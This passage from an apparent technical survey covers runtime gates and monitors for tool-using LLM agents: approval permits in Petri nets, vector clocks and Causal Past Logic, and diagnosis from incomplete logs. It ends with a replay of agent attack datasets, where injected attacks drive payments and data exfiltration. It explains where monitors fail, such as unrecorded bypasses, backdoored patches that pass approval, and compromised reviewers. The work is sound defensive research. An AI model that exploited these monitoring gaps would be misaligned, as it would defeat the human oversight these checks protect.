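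Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat such calls. They tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, in 10,152 runs. In 39.8% of the runs, the agent proposed an equivalent call again. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent.

Single-use permits don't always prevent an action from being repeated. Suppose a user confirms a $500 transfer and the gate issues a permit for it. The transfer succeeds, but the success message gets lost, so the agent requests the transfer again. A gate that records only which permits have been used may issue a new one, and the user pays twice. In a Petri net, the same mistake would be firing *approve* twice for one human decision. The net would still have no more transfers than approvals, even though the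 user approved only one transfer.

Xu and colleagues prevent this with a permanent record for each confirmed action, which limits how many times the agent may carry it out. The gate marks the action as started before it calls the tool. If the outcome is unclear, the gate repeats the call with the same identifier, and the tool returns the earlier result instead of acting again. In 12,000 test runs in which they killed and restarted processes, the system never exceeded a limit. However, the method depends on the tool checking the identifier, and some actions happened twice when it didn't. A net-based gate needs the same precautions, and it has to store its marking where a crash can't erase it.

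Sankar and colleagues also record an action as started before the tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, their gate treats the approval as used and doesn't retry automatically. This prevents duplicates, but it can use up an approval on an action that never happened.

### The size of the net

Computing a supervisor requires a list of all reachable markings, and that list can grow exponentially with the number of concurrent activities. Gu and Zhu's two-phase release process has 32 reachable markings, but five independent copies would have 32⁵, or about 34 million. Data on the marks adds to the problem because the algorithm needs a separate place for each possible value. If an approval can carry any of 100 fingerprints, the place *approved* becomes 100 places.

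The time to compute the most permissive supervisor grows at most with the square of the number of markings, multiplied by the number of transitions. Developers compute the supervisor in advance, so the gate only has to look up the current marking in a table while the agent is working. Monitor places don't require a list of markings, but they can't account for future uncontrollable events in the same way.

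Developers can also compute a separate supervisor for each rule. *Secure Recovery Procedure for Manufacturing Systems using Synchronizing Automata and Supervisory Control* (2020) describes this approach for factories and notes that supervisors that never block a run on their own may still block one together. For example, if one supervisor requires the scan before the test and another requires the test before the scan, each alone lets the agent finish, but together they block both checks. Developers therefore also have to analyse the supervisors in combination. Gu and Zhu leave methods for large nets to future work.

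Some extensions of the model make such questions unsolvable. Ray considers rules with counters that can go down as well as up. If a rule can use two such counters and test whether each is zero, no algorithm can decide in general whether the rule is trivial. Gu and Zhu avoid this problem by computing supervisors only for nets with finitely many reachable markings.

### What the net doesn't judge

A net also refuses legitimate actions that its author forgot to include. *ToolFence* (2026), another gate based on a Petri net, stores each such refused call as a request, which a trusted program or a separate language model reviews. If the reviewer approves, the gate adds a new rule and a mark that covers only that call with those arguments, and the agent has to propose the call again. This makes the gate more flexible, but a language-model reviewer can make mistakes or be compromised by an attack.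 Any supervisor computed for the old net would also need to be recomputed, because the new transition might lead to a forbidden marking.

A harmful call can also fit the net. The net tracks which actions happen, in which order and how often, but not whether a patch contains a backdoor or whether an attacker chose the recipient of an email. Gu and Zhu leave these questions to the second of the four checks, which they don't analyse, and to the tests and human reviews in the process itself. CaMeL, a defence that separates an agent's control flow from untrusted data, deals more directly with such attacks but, unlike the net, doesn't track spent approvals.

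An agent can also do harm without calling a tool. Sankar and colleagues tested their gate on attacks in which the agent's written answer was harmful, such as bad advice to a customer. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 41.0% of runs without the gate and in 30.2% with it. A net-based gate has the same limitation unless it treats every message as a call. Even then, it could control only when the agent sends a message, not whether the message is true.

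Human approval has a similar weakness. If an attacker hides a backdoor in a patch and the reviewer overlooks it, the approval mark is genuine and its fingerprint matches the patch. The agent then deploys the backdoor through a call that passes all four checks.

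## What can be checked when agents act asynchronously?

Gu and Zhu's proofs assume that the gate handles calls and events one at a time, so there is a single order to check. Agents on different machines don't share such an order, because each acts on the messages that have reached it and messages take time to arrive. Even a single agent can work *asynchronously*, here meaning that new input can arrive while it is still busy. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) present a framework that lets existing language models follow a video stream or monitor a computer system while they reason. They note that some coding tools already let users send an agent new instructions mid-task.

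### Happened-before and vector clocks

In 1978, Leslie Lamport defined an order of events that doesn't depend on the time of day. Event a *happened before* event b if one of these conditions holds:

- The same agent performed both events, and a came first.
- Event a is the sending of a message, and b is its receipt.
- Event a happened before some other event that happened before b.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, in which case no message could have carried information from one to the other. The happened-before relation shows only that one event could have influenced another, since an agent may ignore what it receives.

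Agents can track this relation with *vector clocks*. Each agent keeps one counter for every agent in the system. It adds one to its own counter at each event and attaches a copy of all the counters to each message it sends. When it receives a message, it raises each of its counters to the value in the message if that value is higher, then adds one to its own counter. Agent A's counter for agent B is therefore the number of B's events that A could know about.

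In the following example, a tester sends one message to a committer, the agent that merges patches.

| Event | What happens | Clock [tester, committer] |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The tester's tests pass | [1, 0] |
| T2 | The tester sends "passed" | [2, 0] |
| T3 | A further test fails | [3, 0] |
| C1 | The committer opens the patch | [0, 1] |
| C2 | The committer receives "passed" | [2, 2] |
| C3 | The committer merges the patch | [2, 3] |

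At C2, the committer takes the higher value in each position of its own clock [0, 1] and the message's clock [2, 0], which gives [2, 1]. It then adds one to its own entry to count the receipt, which gives [2, 2].

One event happened before another if none of its counters is higher and at least one is lower. T2, at [2, 0], happened before C3, at [2, 3], because their tester counters are equal and T2's committer counter is lower. T3 and C3 are concurrent, because T3 has the higher tester counter and C3 has the higher committer counter.

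### Misleading orders in merged logs

Suppose a central service collects these events and sorts them by time of day, giving T1, T2, C1, C2, T3, C3. A checker that reads this log finds a failed test directly before the merge and reports a violation. But no participant had access to the order in the log, and the tester sent no message after the failure, so the committer could not have known about it.

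That order may also be wrong. If the tester's clock is a few seconds slow, the failure may have come after the merge. Ten orders of the six events are consistent with the happened-before relation. The failure comes before the merge in seven and after it in three, and the vector clocks can't show which order occurred.

Vector clocks do help when records reach the log late. Suppose C2's record arrives before T2's, so the log shows a message being received before it was sent. C2's clock has a tester count of 2, so the service can hold C2's record back until it has records of two events from the tester. This puts causes before their effects but doesn't determine the order of concurrent events.

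### Causal Past Logic

A rule for several agents can avoid the problem by referring only to what the deciding agent could know. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) adds a logic based on this idea, Causal Past Logic (CPL), to the open-source framework ZipperGen. A programmer writes the workflow of several agents as one program, and ZipperGen derives a local program for each agent. The agents then exchange messages asynchronously. One agent decides which way to go at each branch or loop, and ZipperGen adds messages to inform the agents that need to know the decision.

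A CPL rule is the condition for such a decision. It can use the past-time operators *previously* and *since*, which here follow the history of a single agent. CPL has two ways to refer to another agent, A:

- @A(φ) holds if φ is true at A's latest visible event, meaning the last event of A that happened before the current one.
- @A.x is the value of the variable x at that event.

If agent A makes the decision, its latest visible event is the current one. If no event of A is visible yet, @A(φ) is false, and so is any comparison that uses @A.x. Rules should therefore require a favorable report before permitting an action. A rule that instead permits a merge unless @Security(status = critical) holds would permit it before the security agent had reported anything.

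### The code-review example

Bollig's main example has four agents. An orchestrator sends a patch to a test runner and a security agent, and later proposes to the committer that it merge the patch. The test runner and the security agent can send updated results after their first report. The part of the committer's rule that concerns the tests is

@TestRunner.candidate = candidate ∧ @TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) since status = passed)

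The first condition requires the visible test results to concern the patch the committer is considering. The second requires a pass with no later failure or restart. The rule has two similar conditions for the security scan.

The table shows a possible history of the test runner. The last column shows whether the test conditions hold for patch 8 if the event in that row is the latest one the committer can see.

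| Test runner's event | Patch | Status | Conditions hold for patch 8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 7 passes | 7 | passed | no |
| Work on patch 8 starts | 8 | pending | no |
| Patch 8 passes | 8 | passed | yes |
| Additional tests start | 8 | checking | yes |
| An additional test fails | 8 | failed | no |

The second row shows why the rule includes *pending*. Without it, the pass for patch 7 would still count when the test runner switched to patch 8, and the committer could merge patch 8 untested.

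Suppose the committer has received the pass for patch 8 and a clean security scan, then the proposal to merge. Another test has already failed, but the message reporting this hasn't arrived. The latest status the committer can see is *passed*, so the rule holds and the committer merges. Bollig points out that a monitor with a log sorted by sending time would block this merge. But the monitor would need to receive the news of the failure before the committer does.

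A simpler committer could store the last report it received and check that. This works if reports come directly from the test runner and in order, but the last report to arrive may not be the newest if reports pass through other agents or arrive out of order.

### How the monitor updates its state

Each agent runs its own monitor, which stores a vector clock and a table with one row per agent. A row contains the truth value of every part of every rule at that agent's latest visible event, as well as the variables that the rules read. Agents attach the clock and the table to each message. When an agent receives a message, its monitor does the following:

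1. It compares the message's counters with its own. Wherever the message has a higher count for another agent, the monitor replaces that agent's row with the one in the message.
2. It raises its counters to the higher values.
3. It saves the truth values from its own previous event, which *previously* and *since* need.
4. It adds one to its own counter and updates the agent's variables.
5. It evaluates every part of every rule for the new event and stores the results in its own row.

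Suppose the committer has counted three events of the test runner. A message from the orchestrator arrives with a count of five, so the monitor copies the newer row, even though the test runner didn't send the message. A delayed message with a count of four then arrives, and the monitor keeps the row it has. The delayed message can still change the committer's ordinary variables, so a rule should read @TestRunner.status rather than a local copy of the status kept in one of those variables.

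Keeping the higher count is enough because each agent's events form a single sequence. The receiver already knows the test runner's events up to some point, and the sender knew them up to some point when it sent the message, so the longer run of events includes the shorter one.

### The correctness theorem

Bollig proves that after every event, the monitor's result for each rule agrees with the rule's definition. This holds even if messages arrive late, out of order or not at all. The theorem has these assumptions:

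- The set of agents is finite, and all of them monitor the same finite set of rules.
- Every receipt matches exactly one sending, and no message arrives twice.
- Each message delivers the clock and table exactly as they were when the sender sent it.
- Each monitor keeps its state from one event to the next.
- The values that the monitor reads match the agent's actual variables at that event.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that restarts with an empty table or a compromised agent that sends false counters.

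Bollig also formalised the definitions, the update procedure and the theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The Lean proof represents tables as mathematical functions and truth values as propositions. It doesn't cover the finite tables, the code that evaluates the rules, or the bounds on memory. The ZipperGen code could still contain a mistake that the proof rules out for the algorithm.

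The counters have no upper limit, which is partly unavoidable. Bollig cites an impossibility result for the *gossip problem*, in which agents must track who has the latest news about whom. Deterministic agents with a fixed number of states can't solve it if the number of messages in transit is unlimited. In practice, the length of the run limits how high the counters can go.

### What the monitor costs

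Bollig measured the monitor's running time and how much data it adds to each message. The table covers the code-review rule and some artificial rules that join simple comparisons with "and".

| Rule | Agents | Comparisons | Variables | Time per receipt | Data per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | – | 1 | 0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| Artificial | 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.15 ms | 1.1 KB |
| Artificial | 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
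| Artificial | 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.76 ms | 14.1 KB |
| Artificial | 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.90 ms | 58.0 KB |

For the code-review rule, an event takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds, depending on whether it is a local action, a send or a receive. This is very short compared with the time a language model takes, but it excludes the time to encode and transmit the messages. Also, 58 KB is a lot to add to a short status report. Bollig notes that the clock needs entries only for agents that the rules mention, which would reduce the overhead in large systems.

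*Since* is easy to apply to the wrong agent's history. Bollig asked a coding agent with GPT-6 Astra to write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions passed their tests, but one draft applied *since* to the history of the agent making the decision instead of the agent whose status mattered. Suppose the status goes from *passed* to *failed* to *checking*, and the deciding agent receives messages sent only after the changes to *passed* and *checking*. At each of the deciding agent's events, the latest visible status is never *failed*, so the draft rule would wrongly accept the old pass. The coding agent found the error with tests it had written.

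### Justified decisions and correct decisions

The committer's merge was *justified*, because everything the committer could know supported it. But the patch had already failed a test, so the merge was wrong. CPL can guarantee that a merge is justified in this sense, but not that it is correct.

No gate at the committer can guarantee the second property either, under three assumptions. The test runner can find a failure at any time without asking the committer, news of the failure takes some time to arrive, and the gate's output depends only on the committer's own events and the messages it has received. If the gate permits a merge in a run where no test ever fails, it also permits the merge in a run that differs only in that a test fails just before the merge and the news arrives just after it, because the gate has the same information up to the merge in both runs. A gate that never merges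 a failed patch must therefore block some good patches too.

Waiting doesn't solve this. If every message arrives within 30 seconds, a committer that waits 30 seconds after receiving the proposal will learn of every failure from before the proposal, but it may not learn of a test that fails during the wait. Each merge takes longer, and the committer's information can still be up to 30 seconds out of date.

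With a *lock*, the test runner can no longer report a failure at any time. The committer asks the test runner for its current status, and the test runner replies and then records no new status until the committer releases the lock. With two reviewing agents, this takes six messages per merge: a request, a reply and a release for each agent. The committer must wait for at least one round trip, and the reviewers can't record new results in the meantime. If a reviewer reads messages only between long steps of its work, the wait may last minutes.

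Locks cause more problems when agents fail. If messages can take arbitrarily long, the committer can't tell a slow reviewer from a crashed one, so it may wait forever. If the committer crashes while it holds the lock, the reviewers can't proceed. A lock that expires after a time limit frees them, but it may expire while the merge is still under way. Even a perfect lock protects only the recorded status, and the patch may still contain a fault that no test has found.

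The best option depends on the action. A team can usually revert a merge if it later learns of a problem, so a justified decision may be enough. A payment or a database deletion is harder to undo, so it may be worth a lock.

### Searching for a forbidden global state

An auditor may want to know whether the whole system was ever in a forbidden state, such as one where a test had failed and the committer had not yet stopped the merge. An asynchronous run doesn't determine a single sequence of global states, so the auditor can only list the *consistent* ones, meaning those that include an event only if they also include all its causes.

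In the example with six events, the tester and the committer can each have completed between zero and three events, which gives 16 combinations. Four of them are impossible because the committer would have received the message before the tester sent it, so 12 remain. In three of these, the test has failed and the committer has not yet merged. The system did not necessarily pass through any of these three states, because the merge comes before the failure in three of the ten possible orders.

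The number of consistent states, like the number of reachable markings of a Petri net, can grow exponentially with the number of concurrent agents. Craig Chase and Vijay Garg proved in the 1990s that deciding whether some consistent state satisfies an arbitrary logical formula about the agents' states is NP-complete.

The problem is hard even when the agents exchange no messages. Suppose each of n agents has one variable that starts as false and one event that makes it true. All 2ⁿ combinations of values are then consistent, and finding one that satisfies an arbitrary formula is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

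Many useful conditions are much easier to check. Suppose a condition joins separate requirements on individual agents with "and", for example that the test status is *failed*, the scan status is *critical* and the merge is in progress. The auditor starts with the first period in which each agent meets its own requirement. If the vector clocks show that one agent's period ended before another's began, the two can't have overlapped, so the auditor moves the first agent on to its next such period. The search ends when all the periods can overlap or one agent has none left. The auditor never returns to an earlier period, so the number of moves can't exceed the total number of periods.

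CPL refers only to the latest visible event of each agent. The vector clock identifies that event directly, so CPL doesn't require such a search.

### Tests through message queues

Message delays also affect tests run before deployment. A tester must know the order of inputs and outputs to apply ioco. If messages wait in queues between the tester and the system, the tester may observe a different order from the one in which the system acted.

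Noroozi, Khosravi and colleagues (*Synchrony and Asynchrony in Conformance Testing*, 2015) ran into this problem when testing a switch that connects payment terminals to banks. The switch sends a purchase request to a bank and, if no response arrives before a timeout, sends a request to reverse the purchase. Suppose a tester playing the bank sends a response and then receives a reversal request. If the tester and the switch are directly connected, the switch has made a mistake, because the response should have prevented the reversal. If there is a network between them, the switch may be correct, because the timeout may have occurred while the response was still on its way.

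Noroozi and colleagues model the network as two queues of unlimited length, one in each direction, which keep messages in order. They prove two main results about when a test gives the same verdict through these queues as it would with a direct connection. The first result requires that:

- the system accepts inputs only when it is silent, and then accepts every input
- the system can't perform internal steps forever
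- the test sends an input only after observing silence

Earlier work had claimed this result without the second condition. Noroozi and colleagues found a counterexample in which the system takes internal steps forever. The tester, observing the system through the queues, can't distinguish this from silence.

An ordinary agent that takes turns with its user comes close to meeting these conditions because it reads new input only after finishing its response, but an agent that accepts instructions while it works does not.

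The second result covers all tests, including those that send inputs while the system is busy. It assumes that the system can always accept every input. Every test then gives the same verdict with and without queues if and only if the system is *delay right-closed*, meaning that whenever it can produce an output and then accept an input, it can also accept that input first and then produce the output.

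Some desirable systems don't meet this condition. Suppose an agent deploys a release unless the user cancels first. The agent can deploy and then receive a cancellation, but it never deploys after receiving one, so it isn't delay right-closed. If a tester sends a cancellation while the agent is deploying, the message about the deployment reaches the tester only afterwards. The tester then observes a cancellation followed by a deployment and marks a correct agent as faulty.

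If the tester always waits for silence, it avoids this false alarm but never tests a cancellation while the agent is working. The tester can instead accept either order, but it will then miss an agent that ignores cancellations. Noroozi and colleagues mention a third approach from earlier research, in which a stamping mechanism attached to the system records the order of inputs and outputs before the queues can change it. For an agent, the application could record when it passes the cancellation to the model and when it executes the deployment.

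### Testers at separate sites

A system that serves several sites may need a tester at each. *Checking Finite State Machine Conformance when there are Distributed Observations* (Hierons, 2011) studies testers that don't communicate during the test and have no common clock. As a result, a tester may not know when to send its input, because the event it should wait for happens at another site. Different runs can also look the same to all the testers.

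Suppose a tester at one site makes two requests and receives a confirmation after each, while a tester at another site receives one alert. If the specification requires the alert after the first request, a faulty system that sends it only after the second produces the same two local records as a correct one. The testers can't detect the fault, even if they compare their records afterwards.

Hierons distinguishes two definitions of conformance for this situation. Under *weak* conformance, each tester's record must match some permitted run, but different records may match different runs. *Strong* conformance requires a single permitted run that matches all the records. Suppose a release request must produce either "accepted" at both sites or "rejected" at both. A system that reports "accepted" at one site and "rejected" at the other conforms weakly, because each answer occurs in some permitted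 run, but not strongly, because no permitted run contains both.

Strong conformance is usually the right definition if anyone will ever compare the records, but it is much harder to check. The table shows how hard it is to compare a known design with a specification when both are finite state machines.

| Definition | Limits | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weak conformance | none | polynomial time |
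| Strong conformance | none | undecidable |
| Strong conformance | fixed limits on the number of inputs and sites | polynomial time |
| Strong conformance for runs with at most k inputs | no fixed limit on k or the number of sites | NP-hard |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Hierons proves undecidability using Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no algorithm can solve in every instance. Given a list of pairs of words, the task is to determine whether some sequence of pairs produces the same text from the first words as from the second. With the pairs (a, ab) and (bb, b), for example, joining the first words in order gives "abb", and so does joining the second words.

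In the proof, events at one site spell out the first words of the chosen pairs, and events at another spell out the second words. The specification permits every completed run in which the two texts differ. The design therefore conforms exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so an algorithm for checking strong conformance would also solve the puzzle. The printed construction needs a third site for the system's outputs, although Hierons states the result for two.

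The proof relies on runs of unlimited length and on machines that can respond to the same input in more than one way. The NP-hardness result for bounded runs holds even for deterministic machines. Hierons also shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether any test could distinguish two such machines.

Checking one recorded run is easier. For a fixed specification, the time grows at most in proportion to Lⁿ, where L is the length of the run and n is the number of sites. For a run of 100 events, Lⁿ is 10,000 with two sites and 10 billion with five.

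Developers can avoid the problem by designing systems in which every step produces an output at every site. Hierons proves that strong conformance is then the same as ordinary conformance for a single tester, because the outputs divide each local record into matching steps. This design requires many extra messages in a large system.

Another remedy is to let the testers exchange messages. *DCO Analyzer* (2020) presents a tool that examines test scenarios drawn as sequence diagrams. It checks whether each tester can detect errors and choose its inputs using only the events at its own site. If not, it recommends a minimum set of coordination messages for the testers to exchange. Some of the problems it finds come from the system's own design, since a component may also lack the information it needs to decide when to act.

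### Vector clocks in distributed tests

Testers can also avoid communicating during the test if the system attaches vector clocks to its outputs. Ponce-de-León and colleagues use this method to test for co-ioco, the version of ioco for partially ordered events. Without the clocks, separate testers can catch a component that refuses a required input or produces a wrong output, but they can miss a dependency that the specification doesn't allow between components.

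In one example, the specification allows two components to accept their first inputs independently. The components then synchronise, and each produces an output. In a faulty version, the second component refuses its input until after the synchronisation. If that input always arrives after the synchronisation, neither tester observes the refusal, and each component's record is correct on its own.

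The fault is visible in the clocks, which count the inputs and outputs of each component. Under the specification, the first component's output should carry the clock [2, 1, 0]. The 2 counts the component's own input and output, the 1 counts the input that the second component should already have accepted, and the 0 belongs to a third component that plays no role here. The faulty system produces [2, 0, 0] instead, so the tester at the first component can detect a fault in the second without contacting the other tester.

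Ponce-de-León and colleagues prove that if every component conforms to its part of the specification, including the clocks, then the whole system conforms under co-ioco. The proof assumes that:

- each component in the specification is a deterministic automaton
- components interact only through joint actions, which they perform at the same moment
- the specification has no loop consisting only of outputs, and no input competes directly with an output
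- the components attach correct clocks

The second assumption excludes agents that message each other and keep working before the messages arrive. Ponce-de-León and colleagues leave such systems to future work. Bollig's monitor handles asynchronous messages, but it only evaluates rules during a particular run and doesn't show that every possible run conforms. The last assumption matters for both methods because the system being checked supplies the clocks. If a component fails to count an input, a forbidden dependency can look like a permitted one.

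## What can be checked when part of the behaviour is not recorded?

Vector clocks can restore the order of events only if those events were logged. In the release example, if a human approves each release in a meeting and nobody logs the decision, vector clocks can't recover the approval.

| Run | What happened | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | edit, test, scan, approve, deploy | edit, test, scan, deploy |
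| Forbidden | edit, test, scan, deploy | edit, test, scan, deploy |

Let P(w) be the record that run w leaves. If P(u) = P(v), every monitor that reads only the record gives u and v the same verdict. In the STAC example with the deletion, a checker could tell the two runs apart by remembering an earlier event. Here, memory, a richer rule language or a more capable language model wouldn't help, because the whole log is the same for both runs.

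A monitor that raises alarms at random does no better. If it flags this log with probability q, it catches a share q of the unapproved deployments and flags the same share of the approved ones. If 2% of the deployments with this log lack an approval, on average 98% of the alarms are false, whatever q is.

The company can avoid the problem by changing the rule to require an approval *in the log* for each deployment. The monitor can then decide every case, but a gate with this rule also blocks releases that a human approved only in the meeting.

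### Faults that later events reveal

Sometimes a later entry in the log reveals what happened earlier. In the 1990s, Meera Sampath and colleagues worked out when this is certain to happen. They divided a system's events into observable ones, which appear in the record, and unobservable ones. Let f be an unobservable fault. The system is *diagnosable* for f if there is a number n such that the following holds for every run s that ends in f and every continuation t of at least n events:

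for every possible run w, if P(w) = P(st), then w contains f

In other words, at most n events after the fault, every run that could have left this record contains the fault.

For diagnosis, the possible runs must include the forbidden ones. The release net has no forbidden runs, so under that net a deployment in the log implies that a human approved the release. The modeller has to add a transition such as *bypass*, which deploys without an approval and leaves the same log entry as *deploy*.

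*Bypass* is not diagnosable if the log contains nothing else. Suppose a separate register compares every deployment with the approvals given in meetings and logs either "matched" or "unmatched". If this comparison always comes directly after the deployment, *bypass* is diagnosable with n = 1. If the agent can make any number of other calls before the comparison, *bypass* is not diagnosable because no fixed n is large enough.

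Developers can test a finite model for diagnosability before they use it. They run two copies of the model side by side, with the fault in only one, and require both to produce the same record. If the copies can keep producing matching records forever, the fault is not diagnosable. The test takes polynomial time in the number of states.

Diagnosability is more useful for audits than for gates. In the example, the entry "unmatched" appears only after the release is live, so a gate would have to query the register before it permits the deployment.

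### All the runs that explain a record

When a record is ambiguous, an auditor may want to know every run that could have produced it. *Diagnosis of asynchronous discrete event systems, a net unfolding approach*, by Benveniste, Fabre and colleagues, shows how to find these runs for telecommunications networks, where sensors at different sites send alarms to one supervisor. Each sensor keeps its own alarms in order, but alarms from different sensors can arrive in any order. Network operators had asked for all the scenarios compatible with the alarms, not just an estimate of the present state.

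One of their examples has two components, and the second uses the services of the first. A failure of component 1 is always temporary. Component 2 can break down permanently, or it can stop working for a while because component 1 has failed. Both problems with component 2 raise the same alarm, and repairs of either component also share a signal. Suppose the supervisor receives one alarm for each component and one repair signal. Four explanations are possible:

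| What happened | Component 1 now | Component 2 now |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 failed without affecting component 2, then recovered. Component 2 broke down on its own. | working | permanently broken |
| Component 1 failed in a way that could have disabled component 2, then recovered. Component 2 broke down on its own. | working | permanently broken |
| Component 1 failed and disabled component 2, which then recovered. | failed | working |
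| Component 1 failed and disabled component 2. Component 1 then recovered. | working | disabled |

The operator would have to replace component 2 only in the first two cases, but can't tell from the three signals which case applies.

Benveniste and colleagues find the explanations by writing the record as a small Petri net and combining it with the net of the system, so that each transition has to match an alarm. They then unfold the combined net and prove that the configurations that account for every alarm are exactly the possible explanations. The construction resembles the synchronous product used for alignments, but diagnosis keeps every match rather than a single optimal one.

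Every transition in these nets raises an alarm, and the ambiguity arises because several transitions can raise the same alarm. To account for an unrecorded approval, the net must also be able to fire a transition that adds nothing to the log. With this addition, the log *edit, test, scan, deploy* has two explanations, one with *approve* and *deploy* and one with *bypass*. The auditor then knows to ask the people who were in the meeting which one happened.

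If alarms from different sensors can arrive in any order, the algorithm may have to wait arbitrarily long to explain an alarm. It must therefore keep every partial explanation that could still grow, and this collection expands quickly. Benveniste and colleagues give a faster version for a single recorder that always logs causes before their effects. *Partial Order Diagnosability of Discrete Event Systems Using Petri Net Unfoldings* defines a weak and a strong form of *diagnosability* for partially ordered runs, and shows that a finite prefix of the unfolding is enough to check both.

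### Monitors that can answer "unknown"

A monitor for incomplete records needs three verdicts. A record *complies* with a rule if the rule allows every run that could have produced the record, and *violates* it if the rule forbids every such run. Otherwise the verdict is *unknown*.

Standard monitors treat a missing fact as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. The rover must not abandon its mission unless it has detected gamma radiation. In one trace, it returns to base with no sign of radiation recorded, so a standard monitor reports a violation, even though a broken sensor could have left the same trace.

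Ferrando and Malvone replace each fact with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If neither is in the trace, the fact is unknown. Developers can also declare that the monitor can't tell certain facts apart, for instance because one sensor responds to two types of radiation. A monitor they call *rational* can also change which facts it observes while the system runs.

The past-time rules for the release can use three values as well. In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, "true or unknown" is true and "false and unknown" is false, because the unknown part makes no difference. "False or unknown" and "true and unknown" are both unknown. Take the rule that forbids deploying a patch edited since its last test:

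deploy → (¬edit since test)

The monitor updates the value of *since* at each event as before. In the next table, one entry of the log is lost.

| Log entry | No edit since test | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. edit | false | holds |
| 2. test | true | holds |
| 3. (lost) | unknown | unknown |
| 4. deploy | unknown | unknown |
| 5. test | true | holds |
| 6. deploy | true | holds |

The lost entry may have been an edit, so the monitor can't judge the first deployment. It can judge the second because the next test makes the lost entry irrelevant from then on.

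The third row shows a weakness of Kleene's method. If the lost event was a deployment, it directly followed a test and was allowed. If it was anything else, the rule doesn't apply. The rule therefore holds at this event in every possible run, but the monitor reports "unknown" because it combines truth values without evaluating whole runs. Checking all possible runs would give the exact verdict but take more computation.

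*Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) shows how to monitor rules about data values when messages to the monitor arrive late or never. *Monitoring Compliance Policies over Incomplete and Disagreeing Logs* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2013) covers both incomplete logs and logs that contradict each other, as when one system lists an approval that another lacks.

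When a log is incomplete, an audit can report what remains to be checked, which can be more useful than a bare "unknown". *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* presents an algorithm that checks as much of a policy as the current log allows and outputs the rest as a *residual policy*. Its rule language can express all the clauses about transmitting data in the privacy rule of HIPAA, the American law on health records. In the release example, the residual policy might contain only the condition that a human approved release 7 before 14:00, which an auditor could check in the meeting minutes.

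*Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs* (2016) addresses the same problem with abduction, which here means looking for unrecorded events that would make a trace compliant. For example, the log *edit, test, scan, deploy* is compliant if an approval happened but was not recorded. Finding such an event shows only that the run may have complied.

Ferrando suggests that language models could fill gaps in a trace with likely events, and that a monitor should discard any it can't verify. These guesses could help an auditor decide which logs to investigate first, but they can't replace an approval record. When nearly every release is approved, a model is likely to guess that an approval happened even in the rare run where it didn't.

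A gate has to permit or refuse a call even when the verdict is unknown. For a payment or a deletion, it can refuse and request human approval through the gate, which also creates the missing record. For a harmless lookup, approval may not be worth the delay.

### Recorded attacks replayed through MonPoly

The records that researchers use to study attacks on agents have large gaps. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos and colleagues tested how much a monitor can find in these incomplete records. They used MonPoly, which checks logs against rules written in metric first-order temporal logic. In *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, Basin, Krstić and colleagues describe MonPoly as a tool for both live events and stored logs.

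The runs came from three public collections. AgentDojo contains hidden attacks on agents doing banking, travel, office and workplace-chat tasks. Kekatos and colleagues mainly used its 6,899 runs by GPT-4o, excluding 96 without usable tool calls. That left 6,680 runs with an attack, of which 1,931 succeeded, and 123 benign runs. STAC contains 483 attack chains, each ending in a harmful call. R-Judge consists of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe.

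A program sorted the tool calls into types by searching for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tools' names. Five general rules then required an earlier approval for any call that:

- deletes or cancels something
- disables a protection
- moves money
- sends data to someone else
- operates or configures a device

The table shows how often at least one rule raised an alarm. For STAC, it counts only alarms at the final, harmful call.

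| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (successful attacks) | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| STAC | 71.8% | no benign runs |
| R-Judge | 23.6% | 16.3% |

With only 123 benign runs in AgentDojo, the 95% confidence interval for the share that the rules flagged is 22.0% to 37.8%. Across the 22 models in AgentDojo without a defence, the rules flagged between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks and between 16.7% and 34.8% of benign runs, depending on the model.

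The false alarms come from the records. AgentDojo contains no approvals, so the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" flags every payment. The other rules likewise flag every call of their type, as a simple list of forbidden words would. A monitor error is probably not the cause, because four programs flagged the same 347 chains on STAC: MonPoly, a formally verified version of MonPoly, an independent monitor called DejaVu, and the researchers' own program.

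On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate agents also make payments, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of 24 benign runs. On the travel tasks, where agents seldom move money or send data, they flagged 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of benign runs. This trade-off arises because the record omits the approval. A monitor then cannot tell an approved action from an unapproved one, so it can catch more attacks only by flagging more legitimate work.

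In 52.4% of AgentDojo's successful attacks, a rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one call. In another 17.7%, the only alarm came at that call. These figures may overstate how many attacks a gate would stop, because an early alarm may concern a harmless earlier payment or message, and no agent was running to react to a refusal. The benign rate likewise counts alarms, not failed tasks.

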